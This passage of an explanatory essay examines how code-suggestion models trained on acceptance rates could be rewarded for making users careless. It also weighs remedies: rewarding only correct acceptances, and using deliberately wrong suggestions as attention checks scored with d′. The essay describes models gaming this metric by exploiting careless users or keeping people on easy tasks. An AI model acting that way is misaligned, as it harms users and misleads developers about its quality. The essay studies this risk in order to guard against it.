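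Removing the incentive is therefore safe only if the system's ordinary behaviour does little harm, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. Autocomplete may not meet it, because any product that often shows good suggestions could teach people to press Tab without reading. The method also does not prevent a system from taking advantage of a change that has already happened. If the person falls into the river by accident, the agent still takes the short path. Similarly, a suggestion model could show more suggestions to users who had become careless for other reasons.

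### Rewarding code that turns out to be right

Another approach is to let users' readiness to accept suggestions still affect the score, but stop rewarding wrong acceptances. Suppose users accept 30 of every 100 suggestions, of which 28 are correct and 2 are wrong. After months with the product, they accept 35, of which 29 are correct and 6 are wrong. A reward that counts all acceptances rises from 30 to 35, while one that adds a point for each correct acceptance and subtracts a point for each wrong one falls from 26 to 23.

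Evidence that a suggestion is correct has to come from something other than the user who accepted it. Counting retained characters isn't enough, since careless users also keep bad code. Automated tests, code review by a colleague and later bug fixes are better, but they cover only some of the code and can take weeks to arrive. Cursor's two-hour cycle is too short for them, though a team could train on quick signals and use the slower ones to decide on releases.

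Jackson and colleagues expect a similar trade-off as coding agents take on longer tasks. Users will respond less often, but each response will concern a finished piece of work and so give a clearer signal.

### Wrong suggestions as a test of attention

The main objection to all these remedies is that users may accept more suggestions because they have good reason to trust the product. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some changes in users are good, and they distinguish removing an incentive to change people's preferences from adding an incentive to keep those preferences fixed. People should remain free to change their minds for good reasons. For example, a programmer who has learned that the assistant writes reliable test code is right to check it less.

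The acceptance rate can't settle the question, and it doesn't reliably rise with trust. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which two models help people write emails. Both succeed on 90% of routine requests, but the new model succeeds on 70% of difficult ones and the old model on 30%. The new model's first replies are better, so more people bring it a difficult request next. Its success rate on second requests is 72%, against 83% for the old model. If people had made the same second requests of both models, the new one would have been 4.4 points ahead, but the harder requests lowered its rate by 15.6 points. A model could also raise its score by keeping people on easy tasks.

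Deliberately wrong suggestions provide better evidence. The editor occasionally shows one, in the way that *To Tab or Not to Tab* includes them as attention checks, and records whether the user rejects it. A user who has learned when to trust the model should accept more correct suggestions and no more wrong ones. A user who has become careless will accept more of both. Psychologists measure how well people tell two things apart with

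d′ = z(share of correct suggestions accepted) − z(share of wrong suggestions accepted),

where z converts a share into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. It stays about the same when someone merely becomes readier to say yes.

| | Correct suggestions accepted | Wrong suggestions accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 5% | 1.64 |
| Later, if users are only more accepting | 60% | 10% | 1.53 |
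| Later, if users judge better | 60% | 3% | 2.13 |

Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% in the share of wrong suggestions that users accept takes only about 440 wrong suggestions per group, or roughly 240 users who see two each. The comparison group should be new users or a holdout group, since all users might become more or less careful for outside reasons.

The probes can do damage because some users will accept them. The team should keep the errors harmless and ask users for consent in advance, and the editor should undo each accepted probe immediately and explain what happened. People who know about the probes will probably read more carefully, so the test may understate how careless they usually are. The comparison between groups is still useful if they all get the same warning. Frequent probes would teach people to distrust the product. The errors have to be realistic, because a user who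 rejects obvious nonsense may still accept a function call with two arguments in the wrong order.

Trust can also be justified by how good the product is overall, even if users have become less careful. Suppose 40 of every 100 suggestions are correct. The users in the table who only became more accepting now accept 24 correct suggestions instead of 20, and 6 wrong ones instead of 3. Leaving aside any time they save by reading less, they gain only if the harm from a wrong acceptance is less than 1.33 times the benefit of a correct one. An error that a compiler catches at once might do less harm than that, while one that reaches customers almost certainly does more.
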